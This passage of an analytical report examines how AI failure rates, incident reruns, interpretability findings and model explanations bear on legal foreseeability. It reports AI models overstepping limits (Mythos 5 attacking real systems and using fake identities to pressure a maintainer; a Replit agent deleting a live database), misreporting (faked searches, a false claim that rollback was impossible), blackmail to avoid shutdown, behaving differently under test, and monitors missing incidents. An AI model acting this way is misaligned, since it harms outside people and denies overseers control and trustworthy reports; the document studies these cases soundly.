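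The researchers' largest forecasting error was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. OpenAI had known about the behaviour since an earlier model, so in legal terms it had foreseen the kind of failure but badly misjudged its probability. The distinction could matter because courts consider the kind of harm when they decide foreseeability, while the Hand formula uses the probability of harm.

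Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of are even harder to measure. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind at a rate above about 0.003%, the lowest they expected to detect, and they found none. The rule of three gives the same limit for 100,000 replies without a single case. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that limit would still allow 75,000 cases daily. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it is under 10%.

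They also report that their method would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of the first model that did it. They describe this check as limited evidence, based on one fairly common failure. They already knew what the behaviour was when they ran the check, which makes it weaker than a frozen forecast, because someone who knows what a search should find may too easily credit the search with finding it.

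### Searching old transcripts for failures

After a failure is discovered, a company can search its records to see how often the same thing has happened. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

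Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which a model might have had internet access. It found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. After discovering the fourth incident in August, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

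| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Flagged for signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Whole second search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The three rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, and a lawyer could defend any of them as the number of incidents divided by the number of transcripts. The lowest is the least informative because it counts runs in which the model had no internet access and so couldn't break into anything outside its test. A better denominator would be the number of security exercises that actually had an open connection. Counting incidents also obscures repeated failures, since one of the four incidents was four separate runs that all attacked the same target.

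Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the second search works, because a search that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also tested a newer set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the main incidents. These monitors missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. A failure rate taken from logs leaves out any failure that the software reading them wrongly classifies as acceptable.

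### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in its own tests that July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times across seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer or another human reviewer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world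 harm.

Nine out of 43 runs is 21%. Assuming independent runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. These runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts. The institute also stopped every run when it discovered the incident, so some may have had less time to go wrong. The rate depends on what counts as a failure. Counting only the most serious sequence, which came from a single run, gives a rate of about 2%.

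The institute wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." It wrote this after the incident, so hindsight may have influenced the admission. However, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the safety document that accompanies the model, had already warned in general terms that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Whether the incident was foreseeable therefore depends on how broadly a court describes it. The system card made reckless action by the model foreseeable, but creating fake identities to wear down a volunteer is a much more specific behaviour.

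Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its own four incidents. Those checks had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, but it could describe the missing test so exactly only because it knew what had gone wrong.

A developer that releases a similar agent today is in a different position, because behaviour that was arguably unforeseeable in early July had become a standard item to test for within three months. By late September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported a test of this behaviour that the institute ran on an OpenAI model before its public release. The model attacked outsiders in the simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

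### Rerunning the incident

A rerun can show whether an incident was a fluke. In one of Anthropic's own four cases, an internal research model broke into outside systems, then recognised in its reasoning that they were real and stopped. When the researchers reran the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. Stopping was the less common outcome, so the original transcript alone would have made the model look safer than it was.

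Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the institute's worst case from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Long agent runs exceed what a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier steps with a written summary. The researchers started from one of these summaries, which they could edit to add information, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then continued for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

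Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even when the summary contained 16 such edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. When they separately asked the model about the situation, after about four edits it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its behaviour in the reruns didn't change. A developer that tested Mythos 5 by asking it what was allowed would have learned little about how it would act.

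A jury that heard "the model did it again every time" could badly overestimate how likely the incident had been at the start. A rerun that begins just before the harmful act measures only the last part of the chance:

chance of the incident = chance of reaching that point × chance of going on to do harm from there

If one run in 43 reaches the point and every run that reaches it continues, the chance of the incident is about 2%, although rerunning from that point gives 100%. The 100% would matter for a different precaution, stopping a run partway, because it suggests that waiting for the model to change course after that point would have been useless and someone had to intervene.

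Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated exercises to find out how widely the behaviour occurred. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at the permitted task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, but it often continued the attack when the researchers placed it in the middle of Mythos 5's transcript. A company could therefore use the transcript test to argue that any rival's model would have done the same, even if that model had never started such an attack in the simulated exercises.

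Anthropic built its own replication of an incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. Three models appear in both studies.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code in the institute's 100 exercises | Took a severely harmful action in Anthropic's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |

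Both studies found that Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the three models, but their failure rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. The studies used different scenarios and counted different actions, so they don't contradict each other. But if one expert witness had run only the first study and another only the second, they would give a court very different impressions of how often Mythos 5.1 fails. These reruns seem more useful for ranking models than for establishing how often any of them fails.

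### Why the newer models did better

The lower rates for newer models could help a claimant show that a safer version had been possible, provided that the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the investigations Anthropic and the institute published in October reached different conclusions about whether it is. Newer models may have lower rates because they were trained better, or because they more often recognise a test and behave accordingly.

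Anthropic had already made its case for training in September. It found that biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, was less common in its newer models. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which is direct evidence that training can help. Anthropic still called this a hypothesis and could not find a single root cause.

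The institute's researchers don't think they can confidently credit training for the newer models' improvement. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible test of its behaviour in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so far more often. A model that behaves well because it treats the exercise as a test may act differently when it sees no sign of one. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the reruns, but after reading its transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think test awareness may explain part of its improvement.

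These explanations are compatible, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar complaint about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for that model, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema argues that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Suppressing the internal signals of test awareness and rerunning the same exercises would be one way to find out. If the harmful actions returned, the lower rates would be weak evidence that the model was safer.

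### What a rerun cannot recover

The original user does not take part in a rerun. The recorded conversation contains the messages she sent in response to the answers she received, so if the model answers differently the second time, her next message may no longer make sense. OpenAI's simulation avoids this by regenerating one reply and stopping. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit in simulating more turns, but they were estimating rates over many thousands of conversations. In a lawsuit over a conversation that went wrong gradually over several weeks, a single regenerated reply would leave out most of what happened, and a simulated user would add a guess about how the claimant would have reacted.

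Anyone who reruns an incident also has to reconstruct the exact context, including hidden instructions, stored notes, search results and whatever the model's tools returned, because small differences can greatly change the result. Williams and colleagues traced their 21-fold error on calculator hacking mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service. They calculate that without such differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the simulated environment alone must have distorted the rate for calculator hacking at least eightfold. An outside expert would usually have less access to the model, logs and engineers than OpenAI had.

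Good records make a rerun more realistic. In a separate experiment on programming agents, OpenAI used another model to imitate the responses of software tools, and a judge model tried to tell the imitation from the real thing. The imitation passed as real only 11.6% of the time at first. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to live services, and the rate rose to 49.5%. A rate of 50% would mean the judge was guessing. A company can provide the transcript, code and past responses only if it kept them, and the transcript becomes less useful once the new run takes a different path.

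Outsiders without access to private logs can still estimate failure rates. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the forecast rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate for old data, but the forecasts cover average rates for broad kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and would not show what one user's chatbot had in its memory on a particular night.

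Third, a rerun can't guarantee that the model will treat the situation as it did the first time. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Reusing real conversations therefore greatly reduces the problem for chatbots. The problem is harder to solve for agents, which can probe their surroundings for signs of a simulation. In 89% of the institute's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left the model out of their reruns of the incident.

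The measured rate may be too high if a model treats its targets as imaginary and attacks more freely than it would in real use, or too low if it treats the exercise as a test of its behaviour and holds back. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. That statement was correct in the replication, but when Mythos 5 wrote the same thing in the original incident, it was wrong, and real computers installed the software. Researchers can't remove this difference by connecting the rerun to the real internet, because the model might then do the harm they are trying to study.

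## Explanations of a model's failure found after the fact

Rerunning an incident can show how often a model fails, but a court will also want to know why it failed. After a failure, people can look for its cause in the numbers the model computed, any reasoning it wrote before it acted, or its answer when asked to explain itself. Any of these can yield a convincing story, which may lead jurors to conclude that the developer should have foreseen the failure.

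An explanation found after a failure may be true without showing that anyone was negligent. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, phenol had seeped into the anaesthetic, but a careful anaesthetist could not have discovered this in 1947, so Dr Graham was not negligent.

A discoverable cause can also be useless as a warning. Suppose a 1946 manual had listed 500 conceivable ways for an ampoule to become contaminated, with phenol at number 312. An anaesthetist who had read it would have known of the danger, but would have had no more reason to guard against it than against the other 499, unless one easy precaution covered them all.

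It matters whether an explanation is true, whether a careful developer could have discovered it beforehand, and whether it would have singled out this failure from all the others that seemed possible. Experts mostly focus on whether the explanation is true. The Hand formula depends more on whether it would have singled out the failure, because a cause that was one of hundreds of equally plausible ones would hardly have raised a careful person's estimate of the probability of harm.

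### Circuits inside the network

Anyone with a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers can explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when they remove everything else, and working out what each piece of it computes. They test the explanation by switching a piece off, or forcing its activation to a chosen value, and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

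Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and give 1 if either is true.

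In one network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour without error. Each allowed an average of about 536 consistent readings of what its neurons were computing, giving 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers also started from a method for producing the behaviour and searched for the part of the network that carried it out. They tried only two methods and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. Larger networks had more circuit readings, with a median of 38 for hidden layers of two neurons and 910,000 for layers of five, and no network had exactly one.

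These are toy networks, and nobody can count every circuit in a language model to see whether the same is true there. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, so models that learn a great many may have fewer too. But a larger network that the researchers trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues also discuss the argument that an explanation needn't be the only one if it lets engineers predict and control the system. That argument works for an engineer who wants to repair a model, but it gives little support to a claimant's expert who testifies that the developer should have inspected a particular component, because another explanation that passed the same tests might have pointed to a different component.

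Some methods also return an explanation when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 "significant" results.

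*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar exercise with BERT, an older language model. The researchers gave every weight a random value, so this copy had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple classifier could partly predict this from the activations, presumably because even random arithmetic preserves some information about which words went in. A standard correction for multiple tests removes the weak correlations, but not effects that are large compared with chance yet no larger than the same method finds in a randomised network. The paper cites other studies in which most of the popular methods produced plausible explanations from random networks.

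*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model and checking whether the real model yields anything better. A lawyer could ask an expert witness whether she did this. But an expert also has to decide which behaviour to explain, what form an explanation may take and how to score the candidates. The paper concedes that its framework doesn't stop anyone from making these choices so that a favoured explanation wins, and asks only that researchers disclose them. In a lawsuit, each side has an explanation it favours. The claimant's expert might consider only causes that a routine check would have exposed, while the company's expert considers only causes hidden deep in the network, and both could report their results honestly.

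### The model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An investigator can easily read it in the log. Jurors would probably treat it much like a defendant's diary, so it matters how often the reasoning omits what actually influenced the model's answer or action.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are not evidence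 that an explanation is candid. When models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 newer models with publicly available weights, in 41,832 runs, and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The average was 53.9% for hints in which someone suggests an answer, which are the closest to a user pressing a chatbot to agree. The rates also depend on how cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

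Other evidence gives more reason to trust written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), summarising earlier work, says that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that models tend to write out how they used a hint even when they could have used it silently. A model can pick the answer letter given in a hint without writing anything down, but an agent that carries out a 20-step plan probably has to write the plan somewhere. The agent's reasoning is therefore likely to be better evidence of how it did something than of what prompted it to.

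Even a faithful trace is only one of many the model could have produced. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that nobody can tell which sentences in a trace mattered without comparing that trace with many others. They used a fictional office scenario in which a model sometimes blackmails an employee to avoid being shut down. For each of four models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail, deleted one sentence at a time, had the model continue from that point 100 times, and counted how often it still chose blackmail.

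Some of the traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which any claimant's lawyer would quote in court. Removing these sentences for good took one to four attempts, fewer than for any other kind of sentence, and barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the employee about his affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival was closer to a rationalisation than a cause.

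A developer who had filtered out such sentences would therefore have prevented almost no blackmail, although a jury that had read one might think the filter an obvious precaution. However, the experiment tests only the effect of writing the sentence, so it can't rule out a tendency towards self-preservation that shapes the plan without appearing in the text.

The same team looked for the point at which a hint starts to affect a model's answer. They chose 40 questions on which a model followed a misleading hint without mentioning it. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, attached the fragment to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The share of completions that gave the hinted wrong answer usually rose gradually as the fragment got longer. The hint had biased many small decisions, including whether to stop and reconsider, and the word "Wait"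 appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. An investigator who searches a transcript for the sentence where the reasoning went wrong may find a plausible one even when no single sentence caused the error.

The reasoning a model writes during an incident does not by itself prove that the failure was foreseeable, because it didn't exist until the incident began and so could not have warned anyone before release. A claimant would have to show either that similar passages appeared in test runs, which could have warned the company, or that the company was monitoring the reasoning live and had time to step in, perhaps minutes or hours.

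### Asking the model why it did it

The easiest explanation to get is the model's own. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an app with a software agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission, had "panicked" when queries came back empty, and had committed "a catastrophic failure on my part".

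Replit's AI also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) reported as fact that Replit had no such feature. But The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's documentation, which described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin did recover the data.

Only part of the confession can be checked. The log can show that the agent ran a destructive command and that a file of instructions prohibited changes without permission, but not that the agent panicked. A model is also likely to generate an apology when a furious customer demands one. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had berated the agent and even asked it to write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* reports that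 ChatGPT apologised for advice it had never given, that a start-up should hire a giraffe as its chief executive, so a model's apology is poor evidence of what actually happened.

A juror who believed the confession might reason that Replit should have known its agent could panic. The better argument for foreseeability, which doesn't depend on the confession, is that Replit knew the agent had permission to alter a live database. Whatever the reason for any particular deletion, keeping the live database out of the agent's reach would have prevented it. Replit's chief executive later announced that change, an automatic separation of development databases from live ones. Separating the two was already ordinary practice in software engineering, and the harm it guards against is easy to name in advance, so the fix doesn't look obvious only because it was announced after an accident.

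### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a failure that almost nobody seems to have expected, and researchers have been explaining it since. It is a good case for comparing what people knew beforehand with what they found plausible later.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding examples. In each, the user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model then sometimes misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, though it often answered normally. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice, and listed leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the control experiments, in which training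 on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational.

The researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident. In the post *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley explains that the team had trained these models for an earlier project on whether a model can describe what it has learned. When the team asked the models how well aligned they were with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked. In this case the models' self-descriptions were a useful lead, but they became evidence only after the researchers had tested the models' behaviour.

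Before publishing their findings on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in but not identified, and asked how surprising each would be. Lawyers rarely get the chance to run such a test. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, particularly the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result.

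After publication, some people wrote online that the result was obvious. One called it "fairly straightforward" that training a model to undermine people in one narrow area would make it worse in general. Evans replied by citing the survey, and the critic answered that he disagreed with the researchers who took part. Another commentator admitted that he had not expected the result at all, but added, "Not that it surprises me in retrospect". These posts show how quickly a surprising failure can come to look like common sense. They don't measure hindsight bias, because their writers didn't take the survey and some may really have expected the result.

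The survey is closer to the legal question than most evidence a court will see, because it recorded the judgment of informed people who didn't know the outcome. It was small, by Evans's account, and it measured surprise, which isn't quite the same as whether a careful developer would have run a test. It may also have made the results look more foreseeable than they were, because respondents only had to judge ideas on a list, such as "the model praises Hitler", while a developer would have had to think of them.

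Later in 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) explained the misbehaviour by examining the model's internal activations. The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features (2.1 million for GPT-4o), only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The team gave the original and fine-tuned models prompts that bring out the misbehaviour, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning. They then turned these features up in the original model and down in the misaligned ones, and identified the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters.

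In their account, GPT-4o learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad code strengthened its tendency to imitate villains, because a villain is likely to write bad code, and the model took on villains' other habits too.

This explanation makes the failure sound like something a thoughtful engineer would have predicted. If a company had fine-tuned a chatbot on flawed code in 2024 and the chatbot had then urged a bored user to swallow sleeping pills, the company would struggle to defend itself before a jury that had just heard about toxic personas.

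There is good evidence that the explanation is at least partly true. Turning the feature up made a normal GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. It is more doubtful that anyone could have discovered the explanation beforehand, because the search began from the failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone had already identified the misbehaviour, that an automated grader could easily detect it, and that they had ready-made prompts for eliciting it. They also tried part of the search without those prompts, ranking features only by how much their activity changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm still ranked in the top 100. An engineer who read through those 100 would have seen these four, but would still have had to decide which of the 100 mattered. The researchers say they don't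 know how well that step would work without knowing what misbehaviour to look for.

Since mid-2025, developers with access to a model's activations have had a specific warning sign to check, the toxic persona feature. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, this feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while tests of the model's behaviour still showed nothing wrong. The misbehaviour appeared only when the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

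### Disputes over the persona explanation

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona account. The experimenters found a small set of persona-related directions in the activations of one openly available model, Qwen2.5-14B, before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four models to web pages about villains and domination.

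In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account. If one general tendency towards evil were responsible, removing it should help whatever the bad training data had been. But when they extracted the direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse.

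They also argue that the failure was predictable all along. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the model's activations for each of 822 test prompts and its activations for the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data.

This is a real regularity, and it uses only information that exists before fine-tuning. But "predictable" has a narrower meaning here than it would in court. The distance indicates which prompts will draw the worst answers from a model that has become misaligned, but not that the model will become misaligned, and someone would need to suspect that before thinking to measure anything. The researchers also compared averages over bins of up to 20 prompts, which gives a stronger correlation than single prompts would, and they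 reported the best-performing layer of each network, although the pattern held across many layers. Researchers devised this method in 2026 to predict a result from 2025, so it shows that foresight was possible in principle, but a claimant has to prove more than that.

Even if a developer in 2024 had guessed that harmful training data was the thing to worry about, watching only for that would have meant worrying about many models that turned out fine and overlooking some that didn't. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. Stopping the training earlier usually avoided the problem with little loss of performance. Harmless data can also have a similar effect. In *Position* (2026), models fine-tuned on odd but innocent preferences about aesthetics and bodily waste gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, respectively,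 about the same as the 4.0% that another team had reported after training on harmful code. Minor details of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparently instant cure for the misalignment was largely due to the length of the responses in the training data.

Some companies that released badly fine-tuned models may still be to blame. *On Emergent Misalignment* records one commentator who had made a much vaguer prediction, that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. That was reasonable to expect in 2024, and it suggests a simple precaution: asking the fine-tuned model a range of ordinary questions before letting customers use it. Wang and colleagues note that the misbehaviour was easy to reproduce without extensive sampling, so even a modest test might well have exposed it. A claimant could concede that nobody foresaw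 a model choosing Nazis as dinner guests and still argue, without relying on the persona explanation, that skipping the test was careless.

### When a mechanism does show that a failure was foreseeable

By contrast, *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the fabrication of legal citations is partly the result of a deterministic mechanism with a calculable threshold, so lawyers and courts should treat it as a foreseeable engineering risk instead of a random glitch. The paper is responding to a common plea from lawyers who filed fabricated citations, that they didn't know an AI could invent them. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT.

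The researchers' argument would be strong if the mechanism were sound. An engineer who knows that a type of beam buckles above a certain load can't call the collapse of an overloaded beam unforeseeable just because she didn't know which beam would fail first. Their demonstration uses a drastically simplified language model with a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier text when a model chooses what comes next. The model chooses among only four kinds of text, each represented by a pair of numbers (the researchers use three, but the last is always zero). At each step, it computes a weighted average of the text so far, which is also a pair of numbers. To score each kind of text, it multiplies the average by that kind's pair, number by number, and adds the two products. It then picks the kind with the highest score. After some facts and six passages of correct law, the average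 is (0.590, −0.107), and the scores are as follows.

| Kind of text | Assigned numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral facts | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.268 |
| Correct law | (0.8, 0) | 0.472 |
| Unsettled legal question | (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.097 |
| Fabricated law | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.477 |

The model starts inventing cases because fabricated law has just overtaken correct law. A long run of accurate paragraphs therefore doesn't guarantee that the next one will be accurate, and it is risky for lawyers to check only the opening pages.

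But the result depends on the numbers the researchers assigned. If fabricated law were (0.7, 0.5) instead of (0.9, 0.5), its score at this point would be 0.359, and the model would keep producing correct law forever. Nobody has measured where real and invented citations lie in a real model in a way that would show which numbers are more realistic. The demonstration also leaves out random sampling, because this model always takes the top-scoring option. Restrepo and colleagues acknowledge that the model is an intentional simplification, and they built the example around the facts of *Mata*. The example shows how a model could tip from sound law to invention, but it doesn't count as a prediction of the failure in *Mata* because it was fitted to that failure afterward.

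The researchers' conclusion about lawyers is still right, but mainly because a lawyer who files an unchecked brief today has had ample warning from experience, which has little to do with attention heads. *Mata* made headlines in 2023, similar cases followed in several countries, and the American Bar Association issued formal guidance on generative AI in 2024. The researchers acknowledge that courts don't need their theory to penalise such lawyers, and that their strongest legal conclusion rests on existing professional duties.

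A lawyer checking AI-generated citations doesn't need to know in advance which one is false. Looking up each case takes a few minutes and exposes any that were invented, whatever the cause. When one easy precaution covers a whole class of failures like this, a claimant only has to show that the class was foreseeable, which she can do with a sound mechanism or a record of past incidents. If the only effective precaution was aimed at one particular failure, such as monitoring one feature out of 2.1 million, she also has to show that something would have singled out that failure at the time.

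The argument is harder to extend from lawyers to developers. Developers have known since 2023 that their models may invent citations, but they can't read every brief before a customer files it. They could warn users or have software check each citation against a database of real cases, and a court could weigh the cost of either precaution without a theory of tipping points. A validated theory would matter if it let a developer calculate, during a conversation, that fabrication was about to begin. The developer could then stop the model, and failing to do so would be hard to excuse.

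## Transcripts, logs and samples in court

The families suing OpenAI argue that the company had a warning at the time. They allege that its software scored messages for signs of self-harm during the conversations and that nobody acted on the scores. No jury appears to have reached a verdict in a chatbot injury case by early December 2026. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the first American wrongful-death suit over a chatbot, which was filed in October 2024. *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), a 1 December report by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The public record therefore consists mostly of filings, which show how lawyers frame the evidence but can't show that a verdict was biased.

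### The excerpts in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence and under product liability rules that don't require proof of carelessness. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* quotes exchanges in date order, from homework questions in September 2024 to his last night. The parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide, and the complaint quotes a reply calling it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to his mother about his pain.

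The lawyers call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and, later, the "inevitable result" of putting market dominance ahead of safety. Roese and Vohs treat predictability and inevitability as separate components of hindsight bias, and only predictability would support a finding of breach. The lawyers also tell the story in date order, the arrangement in which Miceli, Kennedy and Sanna found the strongest hindsight bias, though events spanning seven months are hard to recount any other way.

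The case has not reached a jury. In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined it with 11 others for joint handling and paused all 12 until a coordinating judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the move, which the Raines opposed. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The cases were still pending in December.

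### What each side counts

The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, support the excerpts with a count of 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. OpenAI's moderation system, which estimates how likely a message is to contain harmful content, allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The counts also appeared in the original complaint, and Tech Policy Press reprinted them.

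OpenAI responded in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (November 2025) that the original complaint had included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". The company submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. In a December update, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

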